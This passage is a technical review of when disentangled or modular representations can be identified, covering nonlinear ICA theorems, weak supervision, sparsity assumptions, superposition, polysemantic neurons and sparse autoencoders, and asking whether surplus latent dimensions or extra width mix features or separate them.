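Suppose that y₁ and y₂ are independent. Their joint log-density is then a function of y₁ plus a function of y₂, so its mixed second derivative is zero. But a and b are independent too, so the same log-density equals g(a) + k(b), where g and k are the log-densities of the two factors. By the chain rule, the mixed derivative is

sin θ cos θ (k″(b) − g″(a)).

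This is zero for all a and b only if θ is a multiple of 90° or g″ and k″ equal the same constant. In the first case, the code only reorders the factors or changes their signs. In the second, both factors are Gaussian, because a log-density with a constant second derivative is quadratic. Independence therefore identifies the factors unless both are Gaussian. With more than two factors, any two Gaussian ones can still mix, so the theorem allows at most one Gaussian factor. This version of the proof needs smooth densities, but more general proofs also cover uniform factors.

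The standard theorem assumes K observed variables. Surplus latent dimensions cause little trouble here because noiseless linear data vary in exactly K directions, which principal component analysis can count before unmixing.

Noise makes it harder to determine the number of factors. *Sparse Bayesian Factor Analysis when the Number of Factors is Unknown* (2018) points out that a linear model with one factor too many may produce a spurious factor instead of assigning zero weights to the extra one. For example, noise of variance 1 in one observed variable could equally be noise of variance 0.5 plus a factor of variance 0.5 that affects only that variable. The paper's fitting procedure uses this ambiguity to add and delete spurious factors as it compares models of different sizes.

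### Factors whose distribution changes

For nonlinear data, assuming the factors are independent isn't enough to recover them because, by the impossibility theorem, some mixtures of the factors are just as independent. One remedy is to also observe an auxiliary variable, such as time, a class label or an experimental condition, that changes how the factors are distributed. The factors must be independent at each value of this variable.

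Suppose each blob image is labeled as day or night. By day, the positions h and v are uniform between 0 and 1. At night the blob stays in the left half, so h is below 0.5. The mixed variables p and q from the impossibility theorem are independent by day, but at night they have a correlation of 0.45, measured on the Gaussian scale on which the theorem rotates them. A model whose latent dimensions must be independent both by day and at night therefore can't use p and q as those dimensions.

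Two conditions rule out this mixture but may not rule out every other one, so the theorems require the distributions to change in enough different ways. *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (Zheng and Zhang, 2023) requires one more value of the auxiliary variable than there are changing factors, and that only separates the changing factors as a group from the unchanging ones.

Hyvärinen and colleagues review a stronger result for time series divided into known segments. If the factors' distributions belong to a certain family and their parameters differ enough between segments, each factor can be recovered up to its own transformation, which may lose information. In the simplest models, where only the variances change, the code recovers only the square of each factor, so it could show how far a blob is from the centre but not on which side.

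Time can also help when the distributions never change. If each factor depends on its own past, it must also be independent of the other factors' past values. Mixtures that are independent within single images will usually be dependent across time. The proofs again need conditions on how strongly each factor depends on its past, and an early version required every factor to have a different pattern of correlation over time.

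Many of these theorems assume K is known. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026), for instance, uses the same dimension for the factors, the observations and the learned code.

### Pairs that share some factors

Two frames from a video of a robot arm may differ only in a few joint angles. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) proved in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* that such pairs can identify the factors, even if nobody knows which factors changed.

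One model of paired images draws K independent factors for the first image, then redraws k of them for the second. A theorem about this model assumes that k is known and fixed, that the factors are continuous, and that images and factors determine each other smoothly. Any model that satisfies these assumptions and reproduces the distribution of pairs must separate the factors.

The rotated code (p, q) fails because p and q both change when a blob moves only horizontally, whereas only h changes in the code (h, v). A model that may redraw only one latent number per pair can't use p and q to produce a pair that differs only by a horizontal move.

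The pairs must also vary in which factors change, because two factors that always changed together could not be separated. The theorem therefore requires that, for every factor, two randomly chosen pairs can have that factor as the only one unchanged in both. Taken literally, this excludes pairs that differ in only one of five factors, since any two such pairs have at least three unchanged factors in common. Comparing more than two pairs would presumably remove this restriction.

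The practical method, Ada-GVAE, relaxes the requirement to know k:

1. The encoder computes a posterior for each image of the pair.
2. For each latent dimension, the method measures the KL divergence between the two posteriors.
3. It treats the dimension as shared if this divergence is below the midpoint between the largest and smallest values for that pair.
4. It replaces the two posteriors of each shared dimension with their average, then trains on both images with a β-VAE loss.

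The theorem assumes no surplus latent dimensions, but the method can handle them. An inactive dimension has the same posterior for every image, so the divergence between two images' posteriors in that dimension is zero, and averaging them changes nothing.

Locatello and colleagues compared 6,000 models trained on pairs with 9,000 unsupervised ones on five data sets. The adaptive models consistently scored higher on disentanglement and usually did best with β = 1, so the pairs made a heavier KL term unnecessary. Their reconstruction loss could also be used to choose good models without labels, while the unsupervised methods had no usable criterion for doing so.

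The adaptive method worked better when fewer factors changed. Specifying which factor had changed generally helped an older method if only that factor had changed. When several had changed but only one was specified, the older method's performance fell because it forced the others to stay equal.

### Factors that affect few observed variables

Other theorems need no extra data but restrict how the factors produce the observations. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (Zheng, Ng and Zhang, 2022) assumes that each factor affects only some of the observed variables. For each factor, there must be a set of observed variables that all depend on that factor and have no other factor in common. The learned model must also use no more connections between latent dimensions and observed variables than the true process does.

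In the simplest case, x₁ depends only on a and x₂ only on b, which makes two connections. If the latent dimensions are rotated mixtures of a and b, both observed variables depend on both dimensions, which makes four connections. The number of connections therefore distinguishes the factors from their mixtures even when the factors are Gaussian and rotating them leaves their distribution unchanged.

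Counting connections is not always enough, however. Take three Gaussian factors and let x₁ = a + b, x₂ = b + c and x₃ = a + c. Each factor is the only common influence on some pair of variables, so the sparsity condition holds, with six connections. But the independent mixtures

z₁ = (a + b)/√2, z₂ = (−a + b + 2c)/√6, z₃ = (a − b + c)/√3

also explain the data with six: x₁ needs only z₁, x₂ needs z₁ and z₂, and x₃ needs all three. The theorem excludes this code through a further condition that rules out certain cancellations. Here z₂ and z₃ both contribute to a and to b but cancel in their sum. Zheng, Ng and Zhang regard the condition as mild, but an alternative of this triangular form exists for any linear Gaussian mixture, so the condition does a good deal of the work.

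The blob images don't satisfy the sparsity assumption. The brightness of any pixel the blob can reach depends on both h and v, so no set of pixels depends on only one of them.

Zheng, Ng and Zhang proved full nonlinear recovery only when the number of observed variables equals the number of factors. Zheng and Zhang extended the result to data with more observed variables than factors, where the assumption is easier to meet because there are more variables to choose from. They also showed that when the assumption holds for only some factors, an auxiliary variable can make those factors recoverable, while the rest remain mixed together. In *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) allow noise that depends on the factors. They first recover the space the factors span, then use sparsity to find the individual factors in it.

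Papers on ICA call data "undercomplete" when it has more observed variables than factors. This is different from a model having more latent dimensions than factors. An XYSquares image has 12,288 pixel values and six factors, so the data is undercomplete, but the theorem still applies only to a code with six dimensions.

Having a surplus of observed variables can itself be useful. Cui and Xu (2026), in *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions*, study statistical models that must learn the distribution of the latent variables from the data. They prove that exact identifiability fails almost everywhere, because slightly different parameters and latent distributions can produce identical data. But when many variables are observed, the ambiguity is small and need not prevent reliable estimates.

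### Factors with perpendicular or separate effects

Building on the VAE's bias towards perpendicular effects, Simon and colleagues assume that the factors' own effects are perpendicular at every point. They also exclude interactions that appear only when several factors change together.

The blob shows how this defeats the rotation argument. Moving a round blob horizontally and moving it vertically change the image in perpendicular directions, but changing the mixed variables p and q separately generally does not. At h = 0.9 and v = 0.5, changing p and changing q move the blob in directions only about 49° apart. These directions are perpendicular only where h and v are equally far from the middle of their ranges.

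Perpendicular effects still leave some ambiguity, as in the earlier example of a ball's distance and angle from the centre of a field. Simon and colleagues resolve it in either of two ways:

- **Independent factors:** The factors are independent and at most one is Gaussian. In the simplest case, where the map from factors to images preserves angles, independence forces the change from one valid code to another to preserve volume as well. After a suitable rescaling of each factor, only a rigid movement does both, which reduces the problem to linear ICA.
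- **Dependent factors:** The factors may depend on one another, but every combination of their values must be possible. Altitude and temperature are correlated, for example, but a heated room on a mountain is both high and warm.

The experiments covered both cases, using 720 normalizing flows and artificial data with three, six or nine factors. The flows without a penalty fitted the data but consistently failed to recover the factors. Adding a penalty on non-perpendicular effects made recovery nearly perfect in many settings, and it worked about as well for dependent factors as for independent ones. The data satisfied the assumptions by construction, so the test confirms the theory but doesn't show how often real images meet its conditions.

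*Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) defines separate factors by their effects alone, without assuming that they are independent or correlated. In the strictest version, each factor changes its own set of pixels. Suppose an image contains one blob confined to the left half and another confined to the right. A latent dimension that mixed their positions would change pixels in both halves, so any model whose groups of dimensions affect disjoint sets of pixels must give each blob its own group. The theorem can't separate a blob's horizontal position from its vertical position, because both change the same pixels, so the two count as one factor with two dimensions.

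Weaker versions allow some overlap. One lets two factors share pixels as long as neither affects every pixel the other affects. Another uses higher-order derivatives to limit interactions between factors, much as Tripod's penalty does.

Both approaches fix the size of the code. Simon and colleagues use K latent dimensions for K factors. Matthes and colleagues require the code to have the same total number of dimensions as the factors, and also consider how those dimensions are grouped. Each group recovers one factor when there are as many groups as factors, and may contain several whole factors when there are fewer groups. Matthes and colleagues prove nothing for codes with more groups than factors.

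### What a few labels add

Labels remove the ambiguity directly because they reveal some of the true factor values. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) measured how many labels are needed. They trained more than 52,000 models on dSprites, 3D Shapes, Cars3D and SmallNORB, with either 100 or 1,000 labelled images. A hundred labels cover about 0.01% of dSprites.

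One way to use the labels is to train many unsupervised models and keep the one with the best disentanglement score on the labelled images. This helps because the random seed can affect disentanglement more than the method does. MIG and DCI disentanglement were reliable enough to choose a model with only 100 labels.

The other way is to add a loss term that ties each factor to a particular latent dimension. With 100 exact labels, this gave the best result in 70.5% of trials, each with a randomly chosen score and data set. It still did best in 67.5% of trials when a tenth of the labels were random and in 64.8% when each factor's values were grouped into at most five bins. When the labels covered only two of the factors, the two approaches tied at 50.0%. A network trained only on the labelled images did worse than either approach on SmallNORB.

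This method ties the first K dimensions to the factors and leaves the surplus dimensions to the usual VAE loss. In the model that Locatello and colleagues inspected, the surplus dimensions stayed unused. But to label the factors, someone must first list all K of them.

*Block Disentanglement in CRL* (Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) estimated the six joint angles of a simulated robot arm from two camera views of each pose, and compared its model with RoboPEPP, which learned from labelled poses. The paper's own model learned without labels, from matched sets of images in which the distribution of a single joint's angle had changed. The table averages the squared errors over the six joints and converts the result to degrees.

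| Model | Labelled poses in training | Mean squared error (rad²) | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acartürk and colleagues | 0 | 0.105 | 19° |
| RoboPEPP | about 1,300 | 0.153 | 22° |
| RoboPEPP | about 6,500 | 0.081 | 16° |
| RoboPEPP | about 13,000 | 0.048 | 13° |
| RoboPEPP | about 130,000 | 0.006 | 4° |

The changed distributions therefore replaced between 1,300 and 6,500 labelled poses. However, the label-free model needed another 1,000 poses after training to set the scale and offset of each estimated angle, and it had the correct number of dimensions.

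### When K is unknown

Most of these proofs depend on D = K. They relate the learned code to the true factors by a smooth invertible function between the full code space and the full factor space, and no such function exists between spaces of different dimension. Counting the active dimensions in a VAE is one way to estimate K before applying a theorem, but the count varies with the training setup, and a periodic factor needs more dimensions than it adds to K.

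Requiring each latent dimension to change the image in a direction perpendicular to the others partly solves the problem. If a model has D latent dimensions for K factors, and every code produces an image that the factors could have generated, then at most K dimensions can affect the image at any point, and at least D − K must have no effect there. This prevents two copies of a factor from both affecting the image. However, different dimensions can still be active for different images, so the condition doesn't guarantee recovery when D > K.

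Acartürk and colleagues aimed to relax the usual assumptions, including a known K, but their theorem still assumes K is known. It applies to data from several environments, each of which changes the distribution of an unknown subset of the factors. Comparing the density of the data between environments reveals which directions in the code the changes affect. If the affected factors have no causes outside their own group and the changes are varied enough, a model that confines these differences to the right number of latent dimensions recovers the group as a whole, though it may still mix the factors within it.

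Only their experiments drop the assumption that K is known. They trained models with 8, 12, 16 or 32 latent dimensions on videos of the six-jointed arm, reserved a block of dimensions for the joints, and penalised differences between environments in the remaining dimensions. They then measured how much of the variance in the joint angles a nonlinear regression could explain.

| Latent dimensions | Penalty weight | Explained by the reserved block | Explained by the whole code |
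|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| 32 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| 8 | 50 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 12 | 50 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 50 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| 32 | 50 | 0.61 | 0.67 |

With the penalty, the block kept most of the available information regardless of how many surplus dimensions the code had. Without the penalty, the block kept less information when the code was larger. The same block makes up a smaller share of a larger code, and without the penalty nothing directs information into it, so this drop is not evidence that extra dimensions increase mixing. The measure also can't show whether the joints are separate from one another inside the block. The experimenter must also choose the size of the block, which equals K when the environments affect every factor.

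In *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022) aim to recover only some of the factors, so they do not need to know K. Their method, DEAR, assigns the first m latent dimensions to m factors of interest and the other D − m to everything else in the images. They choose a D that is probably larger than K. The prior for the first m dimensions follows a causal graph, so those factors may influence one another, while the remaining dimensions have an ordinary Gaussian prior.

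The guarantee comes from labels for the m factors, which tie each factor to its own dimension. It also assumes unlimited data, sufficiently flexible networks and some prior knowledge of the causal graph. Shen and colleagues say it isn't a general proof of disentanglement. It doesn't cover the unlabelled factors, which can be mixed in any way across the reserved dimensions.

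## In other neural networks, does extra width mix features or separate them?

The hidden layers of classifiers, image generators and language models can also have more dimensions than they need. Here a layer's width, the number of neurons in it, takes the place of D. Researchers usually speak of features rather than factors in these networks. A feature is a property of the input, such as "mentions a dog". Most features are absent from most inputs, whereas a blob always has a position. A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones, so a layer of monosemantic neurons is modular.

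### When features outnumber neurons

Researchers usually attribute polysemantic neurons to a shortage of dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress a list of features and then reconstruct it. They use the term "superposition" for when a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

In the simplest case, a network stores two features, a and b, in one number, z = a − b. Each feature is zero when absent and positive when present. The decoder estimates a as ReLU(z) and b as ReLU(−z), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. These estimates are exact unless both features are present. If each is present independently with probability p, both are present in a fraction p/(2 − p) of the inputs that contain at least one. This fraction is a third for p = 0.5 and 0.5% for p = 0.01, so sharing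 a dimension causes few errors when features are rare.

Elhage and colleagues varied how rare five features were in a network that stored them in two dimensions. When the features were common, the network gave the two most important ones a direction each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so each feature slightly activates its neighbours' outputs. The other pairs are 144° apart, and a ReLU can remove their negative overlap. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) similarly describes a trade-off in dividing a limited number of dimensions among features.

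Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, which is a property of directions rather than neurons. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note that this happens when perpendicular feature directions are rotated away from the neuron axes. The code (a + b, a − b) is an example. Elhage and colleagues argue that single neurons are worth interpreting only if something makes their axes special, such as a ReLU applied to each neuron separately. In a VAE, the diagonal posterior makes the axes special.

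A network with more neurons than features has room for every feature to have its own neuron. If its neurons are still polysemantic, the cause must be something other than a shortage of neurons.

### Features that start on the same neuron

One such cause is chance at the start of training. Lecomte and colleagues (2023), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, showed that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough of them for every feature. A longer account of the work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, describes an autoencoder with K features and D neurons, where D is at least K. Each training input contains exactly one feature, with value 1. The vector Wᵢ lists the weights between feature i and each neuron, and the decoder reuses the encoder's weights. The loss is

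Σᵢ [ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)² + λ Σₖ |Wᵢₖ| ].

The first term is smallest when every feature reproduces itself exactly. The second penalises a feature for activating another feature's output. The third is an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights and so favours using few neurons per feature. Polysemantic neurons then form in three steps:

1. The weights start out random, so each feature happens to activate one neuron more strongly than the others.
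2. The first term makes weights grow in proportion to their size, while the L1 penalty shrinks them all at the same rate. Large weights therefore grow and small ones vanish, until each feature has only one neuron.
3. Two features may have the same strongest neuron. If their weights have the same sign, the second term makes them compete, and at least one feature loses the neuron. If the signs are opposite, Wᵢ·Wⱼ is negative, the ReLU turns it into zero, and nothing separates the two features.

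Any two features have the same strongest neuron with probability 1/D. There are K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of collisions is

K(K − 1)/(2D) ≈ K²/(2D).

Half of these collisions involve opposite signs, which leaves about K²/(4D) polysemantic neurons. Lecomte and colleagues trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, and the results matched this formula fairly well. The table gives the formula's predictions, including one for a wider network than they trained.

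| Neurons (D) | Expected collisions | Expected polysemantic neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 128 | 64 |
| 1,024 | 32 | 16 |
| 4,096 | 8 | 4 |
| 16,384 | 2 | 1 |

In this model, extra width makes mixing less likely. The chance that two features end up on the same neuron is 1/(2D), where D is the number of neurons, so it is 25% with two neurons and 5% with ten. With many features, though, some still share neurons until the number of neurons is roughly the square of the number of features, or a trillion neurons for a million features.

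The result depends on features never appearing together. If two features share a neuron with weights of 1 and −1 and both are present, their effects cancel and the network outputs neither. Lecomte and colleagues consider the assumption fairly realistic because most unrelated features rarely occur together. The assumption doesn't fit dSprites, where every image has a position, a scale and an orientation.

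The L1 penalty is also the reason each feature ends up represented by a single neuron, and networks in practice seldom have such a penalty on their activations. The workshop paper finds that noise in the neurons can have a similar effect. Because this kind of mixing depends on the starting weights, Lecomte and colleagues suggest undoing it by duplicating a polysemantic neuron, adding a little noise to each copy and continuing training. Each copy might then come to represent one of the features.

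### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, suspect that mixing is much more general. Under their fractured entangled representation hypothesis, training a network towards a fixed objective tends to split one concept among several disconnected mechanisms (fracture) and to make mechanisms that should be independent interfere with each other (entanglement). Fracture resembles a lack of compactness and entanglement a lack of modularity, but the hypothesis is about all the layers and weights of a network, not one code.

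The main evidence comes from small networks that each draw a single picture by computing the colour of each pixel from the pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre. On a website called Picbreeder, people bred these networks by choosing the pictures they liked, and an evolutionary algorithm altered the chosen networks and gradually added neurons. One line of breeding produced a picture of a skull.

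Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into an equivalent network with ordinary layers. They then gave the same architecture new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The two pictures are practically identical, but the networks differ inside in two ways:

- **Activity of single neurons:** A neuron's activity over all the pixels is itself a picture. In the evolved network, these pictures become symmetric in the early layers, and some neurons correspond to the eyes, nose or mouth. In the trained network they are irregular patches, and the two sides of the skull become symmetric only in the output layer.
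- **Effects of single weights:** Changing one weight in the evolved network can open the skull's mouth or make it wink. Changing a weight in the trained network distorts the picture.

They found the same contrast for two other Picbreeder pictures.

Kumar and colleagues also checked whether the trained network has separate features along directions that don't match its neurons. They examined the principal components of its activity and changed its weights in random directions. Its image still lost its structure, whereas the evolved network's skull kept changing in meaningful ways, so a simple rotation of the features is an unlikely explanation. But they mostly judged the networks by eye, and a skull has no agreed list of factors to score them against.

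The experiment also provides little evidence about width, because both networks have the same architecture. Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the order of learning. In the evolved skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared long before anything like a skull did, and later changes built on it. Kumar and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the same kind of evolutionary algorithm, given a Picbreeder image as a fixed target, produced much more bloated networks than the original breeding had. Gradient descent may therefore not be the only cause.

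The evidence for large language models is weaker. GPT-3, released in 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three trials but failed each time with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. Kumar and colleagues argue that correct answers can hide a fractured mechanism, as in the network trained to reproduce the skull image. GPT-3's errors also don't show which neurons or directions mix which features.

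In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), Lehman and Stanley, two of the original authors, tested whether the difference matters for later learning. They compared networks that compute y = |x|, some built by hand to represent the symmetry and others trained from scratch. They repeatedly retrained each network on positive x only, first towards a different slope and then back. The hand-built networks lost much less accuracy on negative x. Picbreeder networks showed a similar advantage, although large changes of slope could still destroy the symmetry. Lehman and Stanley also state that factored solutions are rare among those that fit the data, which resembles the counting argument for linear codes.

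Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) found in *Are UFOs Real?* that explicit pressure can make a trained network more regular. They trained an autoencoder to reconstruct the network's hidden activity and added a loss term that made this activity easier to reconstruct. In networks that drew a butterfly, the neurons' activity followed the butterfly's symmetry more closely. In a separate test on division modulo 97, the fastest version of the method cut the median training needed to solve unseen problems by a factor of about 12 over eight runs. Faster generalisation suggests a better representation, but it doesn't measure whether features are separate.

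In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, an independent group, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), investigated whether the cause was how the neurons were connected. They kept the sparse connections of a Picbreeder network and retrained its other weights, which produced partly symmetric features. They also started from a densely connected network and repeatedly removed neurons whose activity nearly duplicated another's, retraining after each round. This reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made the remaining neurons more symmetric. Networks cut to the same number of weights by three standard pruning methods scored zero on a test of whether the picture stayed recognisable when single weights changed, so the choice of connections mattered more than their number.

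### More clean neurons, but a smaller share

In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) varied the width of a network with one hidden layer. They generated lists of 512 features, of which eight were present on average, and randomly projected each list down to 64 numbers. The network had to recover all 512 features from those numbers. They counted a neuron as monosemantic if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response to features presented one at a time.

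With 1,024 neurons, networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. In the best of these networks, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the other four had neurons that were nearly monosemantic. The spare neurons therefore made it possible to separate the features, but the loss did not favour separated solutions over mixed ones, so the path that training took determined which kind a network reached.

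Jermyn and colleagues could steer that path with each neuron's bias, a constant added to its input before the ReLU. They started the biases at about −1, so the neurons output zero at first, and a small amount of weight decay then slowly raised the biases until the neurons began to activate. Networks trained this way had similarly high numbers of monosemantic neurons at every learning rate tested. When neurons outnumbered features, these networks also had a slightly lower loss than networks that started without the negative bias.

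Wider layers had more monosemantic neurons, but the monosemantic share peaked when the layer had one neuron per feature. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that longer training would raise the share in the widest networks. Even the most monosemantic networks kept some polysemantic neurons, about one for each number in the input. These neurons responded to most features and together made a rough linear correction to the output.

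Do and colleagues found that extra width made separation less common in a much smaller task. Three on/off inputs each controlled a striped pattern, and the network had to output the sum of the patterns that were on. A network passed if the active neurons in its first hidden layer were, on average, selective enough for one input. Among widths from 3 to 96, the share of networks that passed was highest at 6 and fell steadily as the layers grew wider beyond that.

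Do and colleagues explain the decline with a version of the counting argument. By this argument, almost every network with the ideal width should separate the features, but their formula gives a probability of only 0.26%. The experiment is more useful than the theory, though it had only ten runs per setting and eight training examples. A wide layer could probably fit eight examples while barely changing most of its random initial weights, and random weights mix the inputs.

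Jermyn and colleagues found more clean neurons as width grew, whereas Do and colleagues measured the average neuron's score, which worsens if the extra neurons are mixed. A wide layer can therefore contain a clean neuron for every feature and still have a poor average score. Both networks also received the true features during training, as targets in Jermyn's experiment and as inputs in Do's, so neither result shows that a wide network would find the features in unlabelled data.

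### Surplus latent variables that can be removed

Rares-Darius Buhai and colleagues studied the unlabelled case in a 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning paper. They generated data from known latent variables and trained models with either the right number of latent variables or more. Across several kinds of model and training algorithm, the larger models often recovered significantly more of the true variables. The rest of their latent variables were mostly redundant, and a simple filtering step could remove them.

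One kind of model was the noisy-OR network, in which hidden causes are either on or off. Any active cause can switch on an observed variable, but each has some probability of failing. Another was sparse coding, which describes each observation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a larger set. In both, separation means that individual learned variables match individual true ones.

Extra latent variables can help because training starts at random. If a model has exactly K variables and two of them come to represent the same true cause, another cause may have no variable. Spare variables give the model more chances to cover every cause. Extra dimensions give random linear codes more chances too, but the clean ones must still be found without labels. Buhai and colleagues showed that this can be done, at least when the surplus variables are recognisably redundant.

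These models also include strong assumptions about how the latent variables produce the data. In sparse coding, for example, most variables are zero in any one observation. If only a is nonzero, the code (a, b) has one nonzero number, but (a + b, a − b) has two. Sparsity therefore distinguishes the features from their mixtures, which a plain autoencoder can't do. The study shows that surplus dimensions can make it easier to find a solution the model's assumptions already favour, but it doesn't show that they create the preference.

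### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders apply the same idea to trained networks. They take the activity of a hidden layer as their data and encode it in a dictionary of latent dimensions, usually many more than the layer has neurons. A penalty or a fixed limit keeps most of these dimensions at zero for any one input. Each latent dimension has its own direction in the original layer, so the layer's neurons don't have to be monosemantic for the method to work.

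Classical results on sparse recovery explain why this might work. Suppose that the feature directions are known and have length 1, and let μ be the largest absolute cosine between any two of them. David Donoho and Michael Elad proved in 2003 that if fewer than

(1 + 1/μ)/2

features are present, minimising the L1 penalty recovers exactly those features. For μ = 0.1, this guarantees recovery of up to five features at once, however many directions there are. But a surplus direction that nearly duplicates another pushes μ close to 1, and the guarantee then covers only one feature at a time.

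The choice of decoder affects how many neurons the original layer needs. Shi and colleagues report that for a single linear map to read back every allowed combination of features, the layer's width must grow nearly quadratically with the number of features present. With sparse optimisation, the width needs to grow only linearly, apart from a logarithmic factor. These results assume the feature directions are known, but a sparse autoencoder has to learn them. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) concludes that sparse autoencoders generally can't fully recover the true features unless those features are extremely sparse.

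A surplus latent dimension can cause mixing, as in the following small example. Suppose features a and b are each 0 or 1 and have perpendicular directions in the original layer, and the decoder's directions must have length 1. With two non-negative latent dimensions, the code that reconstructs the layer perfectly with the lowest L1 penalty gives each feature its own dimension. The penalty is 1 when one feature is present and 2 when both are.

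A third latent dimension allows a code with a lower penalty, with one dimension for "a without b", one for "b without a" and one for "both". When both features are present, only the third dimension is active. Its value is √2, the length of the sum of the two directions, so the penalty falls from 2 to 1.41. The reconstruction is still perfect, but every latent dimension now depends on both features.

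If a and b are independent and each is present half the time, the extra dimension reduces the average penalty by 15%, from 1 to 0.85. If each is present only 1% of the time, the penalty falls by just 0.3%, because the two rarely occur together, so the incentive to mix features is weaker when they are rare. In this example, the surplus dimension makes the mixed code optimal even though the L1 penalty is meant to separate features.

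*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) presents a general theory of this kind of effect. It attributes polysemantic latent dimensions to how often features occur together, not to whether they are correlated. This is consistent with the example, where a and b are independent. The theory also predicts that feature splitting, where one feature is divided among several latent dimensions, can occur in narrow dictionaries as well as wide ones.

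In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic observed splitting in a small language model. A dictionary with 512 latent dimensions had one for text in base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. A dictionary with 4,096 had three, each for a different kind of base64 text. Whether this is mixing depends on what counts as a feature. If "base64" and "digit" are separate features, a latent dimension for base64 digits combines them. If base64 digits are a feature in their own right, the larger dictionary is just more detailed.

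Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check results against. Shi and colleagues warn that a sparse autoencoder can score well on common tests even if it splits features. They also cite a 2026 result in which sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several tests. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a large dictionary has recovered a language model's features.

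### Learning many tasks at once

Separation may also come from the tasks a network is trained to do. In a 2023 study, W. Jeffrey Johnston and Stefano Fusi trained networks on many classification tasks at once. The inputs were nonlinear mixtures of a few factors, and each task divided the possible factor values into two classes. Although no term in the loss penalised entanglement, the networks learned what Johnston and Fusi call abstract representations, in which a linear rule learned for one range of factor values also works for others. Networks that learned from rewards instead of correct answers also developed these representations.

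Pantelis Vafidis and colleagues gave a mathematical explanation in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, first released in 2024. A simplified version uses the blob's position. Suppose a network combines noisy evidence into an estimate ŝ = (ĥ, v̂), whose error is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every direction. Task i asks whether the blob lies on one side of a line, that is, whether wᵢ·s > bᵢ, where wᵢ has length 1. The best possible answer is the probability

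pᵢ = Φ((wᵢ·ŝ − bᵢ)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Solving for the estimate gives

wᵢ·ŝ = bᵢ + σΦ⁻¹(pᵢ).

Each accurate answer therefore fixes one weighted sum of ĥ and v̂. Two tasks whose lines aren't parallel give two such equations, which determine both positions. In general, K factors need at least K tasks with independent directions. If the network computes each answer by applying Φ to a weighted sum of its last hidden layer, a linear readout must be able to recover all K factors from that layer. Vafidis and colleagues confirmed their predictions in recurrent networks and found that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, were particularly good at learning such representations.

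The argument works for any width, so surplus neurons don't prevent this kind of separation. But it concerns directions, so it doesn't guarantee that any single neuron represents only one factor. For example, a linear readout can recover h and v perfectly from the code (h + v, h − v, h + v, h − v), even though each of the four numbers mixes them. A linear readout can also recover the two diagonals just as easily, so the tasks don't identify h and v as the true factors, and someone who wants h has to know which direction to read.

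Training on many tasks also gives a network extra information, because every task label carries some information about the factors, and enough different labels determine them. The labels don't count as explicit pressure to disentangle, since they serve another purpose, but an autoencoder that only reconstructs its input never receives them.
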